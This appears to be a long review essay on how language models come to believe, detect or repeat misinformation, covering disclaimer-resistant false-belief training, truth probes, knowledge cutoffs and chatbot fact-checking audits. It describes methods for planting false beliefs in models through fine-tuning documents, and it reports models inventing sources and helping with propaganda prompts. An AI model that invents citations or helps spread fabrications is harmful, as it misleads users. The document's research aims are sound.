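The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than those of 2026. A current model may already correct most well-known falsehoods, which would leave the method less to improve. But it might also learn more from the same examples. The results on small models cannot show which effect would be larger.

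### When models believe what a label calls false

In *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), Penman credits Slocum and colleagues with first observing, in 2025, that a disclaimer at the start of a training document does little to stop a model from treating its claims as true. Mayne and colleagues tested this with much stronger disclaimers. They invented six false claims, including that Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II had written a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents written as if it were true. Among the Sheeran documents, Penman found discussion threads about whether the singer should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

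The researchers then added several sentences before and after every document saying that its contents were false. One notice begins, "The material that follows contains claims that did not occur in any form." For each claim, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the documents for that claim. They asked each copy 50 questions of several kinds, partly to check that it had not just learnt to repeat a sentence. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

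| What the model was given | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without notices | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with notices | 88.6% |
| Documents with notices in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The notices reduced belief by less than four percentage points. Putting reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim hardly helped. Yet the same model mostly rejected the claims when the flagged documents were in its prompt, so it could interpret the notices, but this ability hardly affected what it learnt from training.

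Mayne and colleagues found the same effect in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and with other kinds of label. A smaller Qwen model's average belief rate rose from 12% to over 97% after training on documents in which the claims were labelled as fictional or as having a 3% probability of being true. The effect can extend to behaviour. One model learnt to misbehave from sample conversations introduced by warnings against that behaviour, though not every model did.

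Penman, an independent researcher, obtained similar results with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The model treated the claim about Sheeran as false in 22% of its answers, whether or not the training documents were flagged. For an invented dentist, the share was 0% with flags and 30% without. Penman also ran short training sessions on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, using only a paragraph and five paraphrases for each. With flags, the model identified the content as false in 1% of answers about the novelists and 12% of those about the other subjects. The effect therefore does not require 10,000 documents, at least for subjects the model has no prior information about.

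### Why the position of the denial matters

The training penalty offers a partial explanation. When a document consists of a notice followed by a claim, training lowers −log p(claim | notice), the penalty for failing to predict the claim after the notice. The model can lower this penalty by making the claim more probable only after such a notice, or everywhere. Both reduce the penalty equally well on the training data, because every document has a notice. But they lead to different answers when a user asks who won the 100 metres without including a notice.

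To investigate why models end up believing the claim everywhere, Mayne and colleagues trained a model on flagged documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learnt to predict the documents as well as before while still denying the eruption, so a model can learn from such documents without believing the claim. But when the researchers removed the questions and answers and continued training on the documents, belief rose quickly. They conclude that models are biased towards representing such claims as true, but do not explain where the bias comes from. Penman suggests that the notice may have too little influence because it is short compared with the document.

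When the denial is written into the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the model is trained to predict a true sentence, so making that sentence more probable everywhere does no harm. Mayne and colleagues generated new documents that described two of the claims as myths in this way. Belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other, which was about an invented man called Brennan Holloway. Models trained on many sentences saying that Holloway was not a dentist denied that he was one when asked openly, but sometimes still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the penalty, belief fell to 1.6%. The new documents also differed from the originals in other ways, so the position of the denial may not explain the whole improvement.

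Adding the truth to the notices had a weaker effect. Average belief across the claims was 39.9% when flagged documents also explained what was true, for instance that the American sprinter Noah Lyles had won the race. Belief was highest for the more plausible claims. This is a concern for training on real misinformation, such as the story about a stray Patriot missile, because it is often far more plausible than a singer winning an Olympic sprint.

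Fact-checks may be better training material than false articles with warnings attached, because they often deny a claim directly and explain what happened. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports an audit of four leading models on 63 fabrications from influence operations, which found that even one published fact-check can move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it. The model could have learnt the fact-check in training or found it through a search, but either way it is using a verdict on that particular fabrication.

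It is less clear what happens when a model's original training includes both a falsehood and denials of it. One of the researchers behind *Negation Neglect* recalls an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the most outlandish claims ended up near zero. The effect may also be weaker in original training because the documents cover many subjects, while these experiments concentrate on one claim at a time.

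### Do claims paired with corrections avoid the problem?

Raza and colleagues' format has a good chance of avoiding Negation Neglect. The false claim appears in a user's message, and the model learns to answer with a correction. If the training penalty covers only the answer, the model is never trained to predict the claim as a statement of fact.

Another unpublished test by Mayne and colleagues supports this. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and excluded that paragraph from the penalty, but still trained the model to produce a full document in reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. This may be because it could take the claim from the message without having to store it in its weights.

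Training a model on answers that reject false claims also helps. Penman trained a model on documents that presented the Sheeran and dentist claims as true, while also training it to match answers that called them fictional. These answers came from a copy of the model that had been told in its prompt that the material was fictional. The trained model resisted the Sheeran claim in 95% of its answers and the dentist claim in all of them. But the Vesuvius experiment suggests that such resistance can disappear if training continues on the documents alone. A model trained on claims and corrections might therefore lose some of its resistance if later training data repeats the false claims.

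Training on many different claims may teach a model what a label means. *Negation Neglect* used one claim per model, whereas Raza and colleagues used 1,611. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on documents about many invented facts, with a tag before each document containing its fact. The model then tended to believe new false facts placed in the tag, more often as the number of training facts grew. This shows that a model can learn what a consistent format means and apply it to new facts, though here it learned to believe them. Mayne and colleagues made a small attempt to teach a model that their notices meant "false", with mixed or negative results.

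Raza and colleagues' results cannot show whether their models avoided Negation Neglect, which concerns what a model believes about claims it was trained on. The researchers tested claims absent from training. They also measured whether the model rejected a claim put to it, which is the task it was trained to do. A model might reply "This is false" when a user blames a Ukrainian missile for the damage in Odesa, yet give that same explanation when asked what hit the cathedral. Higher TruthfulQA scores make a general increase in false beliefs unlikely, but they do not show what the models believed about the 1,611 claims.

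### Changing the training instead of the text

Developers may have material that they cannot easily rewrite as claims and corrections. For such material, Penman developed Goggles, a set of small networks that change how a model learns from a document by modifying each weight update before it is applied.

Penman trained the Goggles on about 40,000 documents on roughly 4,000 invented subjects, along with some of the documents from *Negation Neglect*. The original model served as a teacher. It was told in its prompt that the material was fictional, and it answered questions about it. The Goggles learnt to modify the adjustments so that a student model without that prompt would give similar answers. Preparing one set took about 190 hours of processor time.

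Penman then used the finished Goggles to train models on claims that had not been used to prepare the Goggles. The documents carried no notices, but the models treated the Sheeran claim as false in 94% of answers and the claim about the invented dentist as false in 76%. In the short sessions, the figures were 89% for the novelists and 94% for the other subjects. Scores on two general tests did not clearly fall.

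The method has been tried on only one model, which has 8 billion parameters, and each model and type of label needs its own Goggles. Goggles also stop working if the main training uses smaller steps than those used to prepare them. A developer has to decide which documents are false before applying Goggles. They can therefore stop a model from absorbing known falsehoods, but Penman did not test whether the model becomes better at rejecting falsehoods it has never seen. Penman designed the preparation to discourage any change in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

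### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to test whether Raza and colleagues' format causes Negation Neglect. One could take a thousand false claims that a model initially rejects and train separate copies of the model on them, each in a different format. The first copy would receive each claim as a user's message and learn to predict only the correction. The second would receive the same pairs but learn to predict the claim as well. The third would train on documents that assert the claims under a notice that they are false, and the fourth on documents that deny the claims within each sentence. Every copy would need the same number of claims and the same amount of text about each.

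The researchers would then ask each copy about the subjects of the claims without stating the claims. They could ask what hit the cathedral in Odesa, for example, or request a short history of the building. They would repeat the questions after further training on ordinary text, to check whether the corrections had worn off. They would also separately test the copies on true and false claims from after the model's knowledge cutoff, to see whether any of the formats also helps with new misinformation.

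If belief rose only in the second copy, developers could prevent the problem by leaving the false claims out of the penalty. This is a routine setting in fine-tuning software and would take almost no extra effort. If belief rose in both copies, the corrections would be increasing belief in the falsehoods, and adding more corrections to the training data could make the model worse.

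## Judging new claims from what a model already knows

A language model can use facts it learnt from ordinary text to detect a new falsehood that no fact-checker has labelled, but those facts help much less with events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

### How stored facts expose a false claim

Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2025 and its users come across four false claims after the fire at the Kyiv monastery six months later. Only the claim about photographers really circulated, and the other three are invented for this example.

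The easiest claim to reject is "The monastery dates from the nineteenth century, so nothing old was at risk." The model was trained on many texts that date the monastery to the eleventh century, and that date alone contradicts the claim.

A model may never have read a denial of the claim that a Ukrainian Patriot missile hit the theatre in Mariupol in March 2022. It can still reject the claim if it recalls when the theatre was attacked and when Ukraine received its first Patriots, and compares the two dates. The Patriots arrived in April 2023, more than a year after the attack.

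No stored fact rules out the claim that photographers had waited on rooftops for the strike. The model would have to reason that, for the claim to be true, several people must have known the target in advance and kept quiet, which is very unlikely. This judgement about plausibility will sometimes be wrong, because unlikely things happen.

The last claim is "Russia launched 60 missiles and 580 drones at Ukraine that night." The real figures were 70 and 611. Russia had already launched attacks of about this size in 2025, so the false numbers fit everything the model has learnt as well as the true ones do. The exact number of drones is arbitrary, so the model cannot work it out by reasoning.

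Stored facts also go out of date, which can make a model reject true claims. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention. The model relied on older American standards and did not mention that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024. It might well have rejected a true claim about the new limit.

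### Three tests split by date

If models depend on stored facts, they should do worse on claims about events after their cutoff. Three studies tested this, and all included GPT-4o without web access. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used about 6,000 claims from fact-checking sites and older datasets. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) used 61,514 claims in 30 languages, and *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 20,435 claims in Chinese. Two found that GPT-4o did worse on later claims, and the other found that it did better.

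| Study | Where it divides the claims | GPT-4o, earlier claims | GPT-4o, later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Before 2024 and from 2025 | 70.1% | 48.7% |
| *CANDY* | At each model's cutoff | 86.2% | 76.2% |
| Saju and colleagues | At each model's cutoff | 72.6% | 80.5% |

*RealFactBench* calls its figures accuracy in the text but macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, in the table. GPT-4o's Matthews coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing, fell from 0.405 on the earlier claims to −0.022 on the later ones. Of the seven models compared, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.291) and Moonshot-V1 (0.183) did clearly better than chance on the later claims. Judging from the reported percentages, there were probably about 400 later claims, so a coefficient within about 0.1 of zero could be luck.

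The later claims were hard for most models, but the size of the drop may be misleading. The general-knowledge claims that Yang and colleagues took from older datasets probably all belong to the earlier group, so the two groups may differ in more than their dates. Mixing types of claim can also raise a score. GPT-4o's coefficient was 0.292 on the whole benchmark but no higher than 0.190 on any of the three types of claim in it. This can happen if most claims of one type are true and most of another are false, because a model can then improve its score by recognising the type.

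*CANDY* makes a fairer comparison because it has similar numbers of true and false claims overall, so a model that called everything false would get only about half of them right. The models' average accuracy fell from 77.3% on claims from before their cutoffs to 70.4% on later ones. A smaller experiment tested whether the later claims were harder. GPT-4o got 78% of 70 earlier questions right and 71% of 70 later ones. Undergraduates working without help got about 72% right on both sets, and master's students got about 73%. This suggests the later questions were probably not inherently harder, although GPT-4o's drop amounts to only five questions.

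Models can also give convincing reasons for wrong verdicts about new events. In one example from *CANDY*, a model confirmed a false rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed twelve people over a land dispute. The model cited a police report and a statement by the local government, but the police said no such case had occurred.

### Why one study found better results on later claims

Saju and colleagues found the largest improvement for GPT-3.5, from 66.1% before its cutoff to 79.8% after it. They suggest that developers may have trained closed models on newer data after the official cutoff. *LLMLagBench* offers a way to check this, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model scores the answers, and an algorithm looks for dates when scores suddenly drop.

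GPT-4o's scores dropped at the end of October 2023, the cutoff month OpenAI gives. Leaked information therefore probably doesn't explain its better results on later claims, although OpenAI could have trained it not to answer questions about events it had read about. Leaked information is a more plausible explanation for GPT-3.5. Its scores dropped in September 2021, its official cutoff, and again in April 2022, so it probably had some information about the months between.

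An official cutoff can also be too late. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1 70B, but Pęzik and colleagues found drops in February and September 2023. A test that relies on Meta's date counts some claims as familiar when the model has little information about them, which would make any drop at the cutoff look smaller than it is.

Recurring stories could have a similar effect. A claim posted in 2024 may repeat a vaccine rumour from 2021 that fact-checkers rejected in text the model was trained on. Saju and colleagues acknowledge that a claim's date is only a rough guide to whether its subject is new. Recurring stories could explain why accuracy did not fall, but they do not readily explain why it rose.

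A change in the proportion of false claims could explain the rise. Suppose a model rejects 85% of false claims and accepts 50% of true ones, whatever their date. If 65% of earlier claims and 87% of later ones are false, its accuracy rises from 72.8% to 80.5%, even though it is no better at telling true claims from false ones. A change of this kind is plausible because many of the claims up to 2020 came from an older dataset and the later ones from a different feed, and fact-checkers publish few verdicts of "true". GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict also rose by about 10% with each later year of claims. This steady trend fits a gradual change in the collection better than a sudden change at the cutoff.

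Accuracy also leaves out the claims for which a model gave no verdict. GPT-4o returned "no verdict" for 43% of all claims. Its overall accuracy of 73.3% must refer to the other 57%, because the two figures add up to more than 100%, so it gave a correct verdict on only about 42% of all claims. If it returned "no verdict" for more of the difficult claims from after its cutoff, that would also have raised its accuracy.

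The result from Saju and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that models can judge new events. The best explanation seems to be that the labels were guessable, but confirming this would require knowing how often each model accepted true claims and rejected false ones before and after its cutoff. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have later cutoffs and so recognise more events, but every model eventually has to judge claims about events after its cutoff.

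### False premises in questions

In these tests, the models were told to judge a claim. But users often take a false claim for granted and ask about something else, such as how far they should live from a 5G mast to avoid radiation. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) draws on 357 such messages from chatbot logs and social media, plus 1,728 written by GPT-4. Another language model graded the replies from 1, for accepting the false premise, to 5, for fully correcting it. Its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 queries.

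Llama 3.1 70B accepted the false premise in 57% of its replies, GPT-4 in 37%, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in 26%. The models did much better when users asked directly whether a claim was true. In a multiple-choice test on the same false claims and matching true ones, Llama 3.1 70B chose the right answer 81.8% of the time, so it often had the information to reject a premise but did not use it.

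Models did even worse on false claims that first appeared in 2025. Most accepted the premise in more than 70% of replies and rarely suggested checking it. The sample was small, since these claims must come from the 58 that the researchers found through Snopes articles, because the chatbot logs predate 2025.

Models were less likely to object to false premises when they were uncertain, although uncertainty should have made them more careful. Guo, Xu and Ritter measured uncertainty as the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the probabilities that a model gave to "true", "false" and "I don't know". Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it rates all three as equally likely. In three models, the correlation between entropy and the quality of replies to false premises was between −0.47 and −0.55.

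The wording of the query mattered too. The models did worst when a question relied on a false claim without stating it, as in the example about the 5G mast, and accepted the premise in about 60% of these cases. Phrasing a claim as a question can help. When *CANDY* turned claims that had often caused errors into questions, only 14% of GPT-4o's explanations still contained invented facts.

Training also seems to help. Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose training included questions with false premises, corrected over 12% more false premises than the original. In a simpler method called Self-Alert, the model first checks the query for misinformation and then gets a warning if it finds any. This improved GPT-4's results by 13.4%, but most replies still scored only 1 or 2. Neither method can give a model information it lacks.

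### Looking for truth inside a model

If a model has the right information but answers wrongly, a program might still read that information from the model's activations, which include a list of numbers for every token at each layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read these numbers. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer.

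1. **Choose the statements.** They used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and kept 478 for testing.
2. **Record the activations.** The model read each statement, and a program saved its activations at the final full stop, by which point the model had processed the whole sentence.
3. **Centre the numbers.** The program subtracted the average activations of the training statements from each list.
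4. **Train the probe.** As with a simple text classifier, the program adjusted one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, here so that the score was close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

Researchers train a separate probe for each layer of the language model, without changing the model. They call a probe's list of weights a truth direction, because true statements lie further along it than false ones.

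The probe could score high on similar statements without detecting truth. On sentences about cities, for example, it could succeed by detecting whether the city and country belong together. "The city of Paris is not in France" would expose this mistake, because Paris and France belong together but the sentence is false.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers, known as probes, in 2023 to predict from a model's activations whether statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes failed on negations. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes how other early researchers found a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They found that models could represent whether a fact was true even when they gave the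 wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark then reported that truth directions transferred to new topics and to negated statements.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a reanalysis, supports part of their result. It compared their probes with classifiers that saw only the wording. After training on statements about cities and their negations, a wording-only classifier got 50% of negated statements about Spanish–English translations right, which is chance. The probes got 96% right for one Llama-2 model and 99% for a larger one, so they had found something beyond the wording that carried over to a new subject.

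In the same reanalysis, probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another clearly failed on statements with "smaller". The smaller model's probe got only 7% of these right, and the larger model's got 55%. A probe that had learnt to check whether the bigger number came first would get all of them wrong.

### Layers, negation and harder tasks

Whether a probe handles negation depends partly on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues found that, from the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. An earlier study had concluded that models represent truth along two directions, one of which reverses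 when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues argue that this study examined a layer at which the model had not finished processing the negation.

Further training of the language model can also change the result. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that when OLMo 2 and Apertus had completed only their first stage of training, probes trained on simple statements ranked negated ones the wrong way round. Once the models were fine-tuned, probes trained in the same way ranked them correctly. This agrees with a suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

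Transfer is much weaker when a model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. The model represented the answer to some extent, but not along the direction a probe learned from the shorter lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. Judging the invented claim about Mariupol requires comparing two dates, so a probe trained on simple facts might misjudge it even if the model could work out the answer.

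Small changes to the input can also change how a model represents truth. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Adding the question improved transfer in some cases. With it, probes trained on sums with two operations judged facts about cities almost perfectly. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that representations of truth deteriorate under superficial changes to how a statement appears, across several models and kinds of probe. Training probes on more varied material may help. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes transferred better after training on more than 40 datasets.

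The evidence now favours limited transfer. Probes can detect truth in new subjects when the statements are short and the facts familiar, but a probe that works on capital cities may fail on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Most social media posts are far messier than these test sentences. Poulis and colleagues tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

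Even a perfect probe could not detect that the claim about 580 drones is false. It uses only what the model computes from the text and its weights. The developers fixed those weights before the attack, so they would be the same if Russia really had launched 580 drones. The probe's score could therefore reflect only how plausible or familiar the claim seemed. A probe can help when a model fails to use what it has learnt, as with many false premises, but it cannot supply facts from after the model's training.

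### Abstaining on recent events

A model that lacks the facts can decline to answer. To measure how often models do this, Pęzik and colleagues told them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. The table shows how often four models declined before the first drop in their scores and after the last one.

| Model | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|
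| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% |

All four models declined more often when asked about later events, so they could recognise some of the gaps in their knowledge. But GPT-OSS-120B still answered about two thirds of the questions, and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, answered nearly seven in eight. Caution can also keep a model from using what it knows. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and it declined 46.8% of questions about events between those dates even though it had some information about them.

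Models abstain less reliably when they judge claims than when they answer open questions. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of questions about events after the date at which its scores dropped. In Yang and colleagues' test, it answered "Unknown" for only 29% of claims from 2025, compared with 7.5% of claims from before 2024, and its verdicts on the rest of the 2025 claims were no better than chance. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the tasks also differed. An open question about a new event requires a particular name or date, whereas a model can always guess whether a claim is true. The instructions differed too, since Yang and colleagues told the models to act as fact-checking experts and give detailed reasons.

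A model that does not know its own cutoff cannot reliably tell which events came later. When Pęzik and colleagues asked models for their cutoff, Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its developer says July 2024 and the model's scores dropped in September 2023. On time-sensitive claims, the models in *CANDY* mentioned their cutoff without being asked less than 30% of the time on average, although Yi-large did so more than 95% of the time. These claims may have been in the training data, so the figures do not show how often models mention their cutoff when a claim is new.

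Many claims also give no sign of their age. A model trained up to December 2025 could recognise that an event dated 15 June 2026 was new to it, provided it had the correct cutoff date. A post saying only that "a Patriot has just hit a cathedral" could refer to Odesa in 2023. Developers can give a model both its own training cutoff and the post's date, so that it can at least recognise when it needs outside evidence.

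## Checking new claims by searching for evidence

A model cannot tell from its stored knowledge that the claim about 60 missiles and 580 drones on the night of the monastery fire is invented, but it can easily find out by searching, since news reports give the real numbers. This works even if nobody has checked the claim or seen it before. But someone reliable must have written about the event, the search must find that account, and the model must use it properly.

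### From a claim to a verdict

A checker that relies on retrieval has to get through roughly six steps.

1. It isolates the claim. A post might read "Only 580 drones and they STILL couldn't protect the Lavra!" The program has to extract the number, add the date and the attacker, and drop the taunt, which nobody can check.
2. It writes search queries. "Number of drones, Russian attack on Ukraine, 15 June 2026" is neutral. "Why couldn't Ukraine stop 580 drones" favours pages that already accept the number.
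3. It retrieves documents and ranks them by how well they match the query. The best match for a false claim may be the page that started it.
4. It weighs the sources by asking who could have known, who had an interest in the answer and which reports merely copy another.
5. It compares the evidence with the claim. A count of drones shot down, for example, neither supports nor contradicts a count of drones launched.
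6. It gives a verdict, or abstains if the reliable sources disagree or do not cover the claim.

Errors accumulate across the six steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 74% of the time.

A checker can fail at the fifth step even with good sources. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a chatbot benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. One question was how many migrants reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Google's Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the answer wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August.

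### What still has to generalise

A checker that searches for evidence can keep working without a growing list of false claims. A model can learn to write queries and compare numbers from examples about elections, then use the same skills to check claims about a missile attack. The procedure has to generalise to new subjects, but it contains no information about particular claims that could go out of date.

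Judging sources is harder to extend to new cases. Developers can block known propaganda sites, but propagandists can open new ones. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, in March 2025 and then began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Other chatbots mistook Russian propaganda sites for old newspapers with similar names. Still, a list of bad sources covers more than a list of false claims, because each entry applies to whatever that source publishes next.

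Chatbots can avoid much of this work by finding a fact-check and repeating its verdict. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that assistants with web search rely strongly on fact-checking sites. This is close to claim matching, and it likewise depends on someone else having already checked the claim.

This shortcut works badly for true claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8.0% of the verdicts in a collection of 118,112 professionally checked claims were "true" or "mostly true". Yet people also ask about posts that may well be accurate. Grok, the chatbot on X, judged 51.4% of the posts users asked about to be true, counting only its true-or-false answers. Grok was surely wrong about some of these, but a checker that treated the lack of a confirming fact-check as a bad sign would constantly raise false alarms. A checker therefore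 needs to be able to use ordinary reporting as well.

### A test with 30 questions

NPR and NewsGuard's test, which included the monastery claim, covered 15 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. All of them first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading question that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

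NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was rated a complete failure, and one that did only some of them was rated muddled. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three quarters of their answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI and edited by a journalist, reports that chatbots failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers (7%) and search engines in 18 of 120 pages of results (15%). The remaining chatbot answers, roughly thirty, were muddled. In one of them, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying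 illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim had appeared in a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI warned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

The search engines' AI summaries debunked most of the narratives but did worse than the ordinary results, failing completely more often. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, whereas Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that many of the answers NPR marked as failures contained useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

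The comparison somewhat favors search engines, because a page passed if it had one good link, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it. A bigger problem is that the test used only 15 narratives. Each accounted for 12 chatbot answers, which is also the total number of complete failures, so choosing different narratives could have changed the ranking.

NewsGuard had already fact-checked every narrative in the test, and some of the stories had been around for months. The results are therefore better evidence of whether chatbots can find and use a correction than of whether they can reject false claims that nobody has checked.

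### Why an earlier audit looked so much worse

A year earlier, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% in August 2024. NewsGuard blamed the increase on web search, which had led chatbots to answer every question when they had previously declined 31%.

The same figures allow a milder reading. In 2024, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 18% of cases and declined to answer in 31%, so they debunked it in the other 51%. In 2025, they debunked 65%. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is worse but far from double. The most worrying case is Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. It debunked every claim in 2024 but repeated 47% in 2025, and a drop in refusals can't explain that change.

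The 35% and the 2026 results come from two tests that differ in almost every respect. Chatbots may have improved, but comparing these results doesn't show that they improved enormously.

| | NewsGuard, August 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the claims | Tested in the month they were spreading | Up to about seven months |
| Types of prompt | Innocent, leading and malign | Neutral and leading |
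| Chatbots | Ten | Six |
| Result | 35% repeated the claim | About 75% debunked it, 7% failed completely |

A claim's age probably matters most when the misinformation is new. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that chatbots begin to cite debunks and reliable reports as these appear, so repeating an audit weeks later will give different results. An informal retest published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) fits this explanation. In November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two false claims from an earlier NewsGuard audit and linked to fact-checks of them.

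The malign prompts imitate a propagandist who wants material to distribute, so they also measure whether a chatbot will knowingly help. A chatbot that writes the material may have recognised the claim as false. The choice of chatbots affected the results too, because the later test left out Inflection's chatbot, which had the worst result in 2025, 57%. The Decoder gives 2025 rates for five of the six chatbots in the later test, and these average 29%.

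NewsGuard sells data on the reliability of news sources, and AI developers are potential customers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose their sources badly. NPR coded the answers itself in the 2026 test, which reduces this concern, but NewsGuard supplied the narratives and the fact-checks that NPR used to judge the answers.

### How much a published check helps

Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers studied how much chatbots depend on existing verdicts by testing them on false narratives with little credible coverage, some of which fact-checkers had addressed. Abu-Fadel reports that models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. They failed to reject the unchecked narratives more than three times as often (24% versus 7%).

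The 76% is encouraging because it suggests that models can often judge claims correctly without a fact-checker's verdict. The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret because fact-checkers prefer claims that are easy to disprove. Models might therefore have done better on the checked narratives even if nobody had published anything about them.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking models about the same claim before and after a fact-check is published. Full Fact (2026) did this with fake content and false claims that its staff were about to write about, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. Several models gave misinformation beforehand and some also did so afterwards, so a published check doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The search still has to find the check and rank it above pages that repeat the falsehood, and the model has to match the check to the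 claim or, for a fake image, to the same picture.

Even this design can mislead if researchers ask each question only once, because chatbots do not always give the same answer. In Full Fact's separate benchmark, five chatbots received the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation. But several gave inconsistent answers when asked when England had last won a major football trophy, correctly saying 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July and there were plenty of reliable sources for the change.

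Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong 30% of the time, at random, and a new fact-check makes no difference. If the question is asked once before the fact-check is published and once after, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the chatbot answers wrongly and then correctly, which would make it look as if the fact-check had corrected the error. To measure the real effect, researchers would have to ask each question many times before and after publication.

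Another approach is to give the model good evidence and see what improves. A 2025 study led by Matthew DeVerna tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so rating a "False" claim "Pants on Fire" presumably counted as an error. The models did badly but improved when given curated evidence, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

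A model that checks a claim by searching the open web has to write queries, find the right pages and decide which to trust before it can compare the claim with a document. Giving the model curated evidence removes those steps. If a model does much better with curated documents than with open search, it needs help with those steps. But someone has to collect the documents first, so curated evidence isn't available when a claim first appears.

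### When only the originators have written about a claim

In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A Russian influence operation had invented the remark, and six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. Most news organisations have no reason to report that a politician did not say something, so a search for the remark would mainly have returned material from the operation itself.

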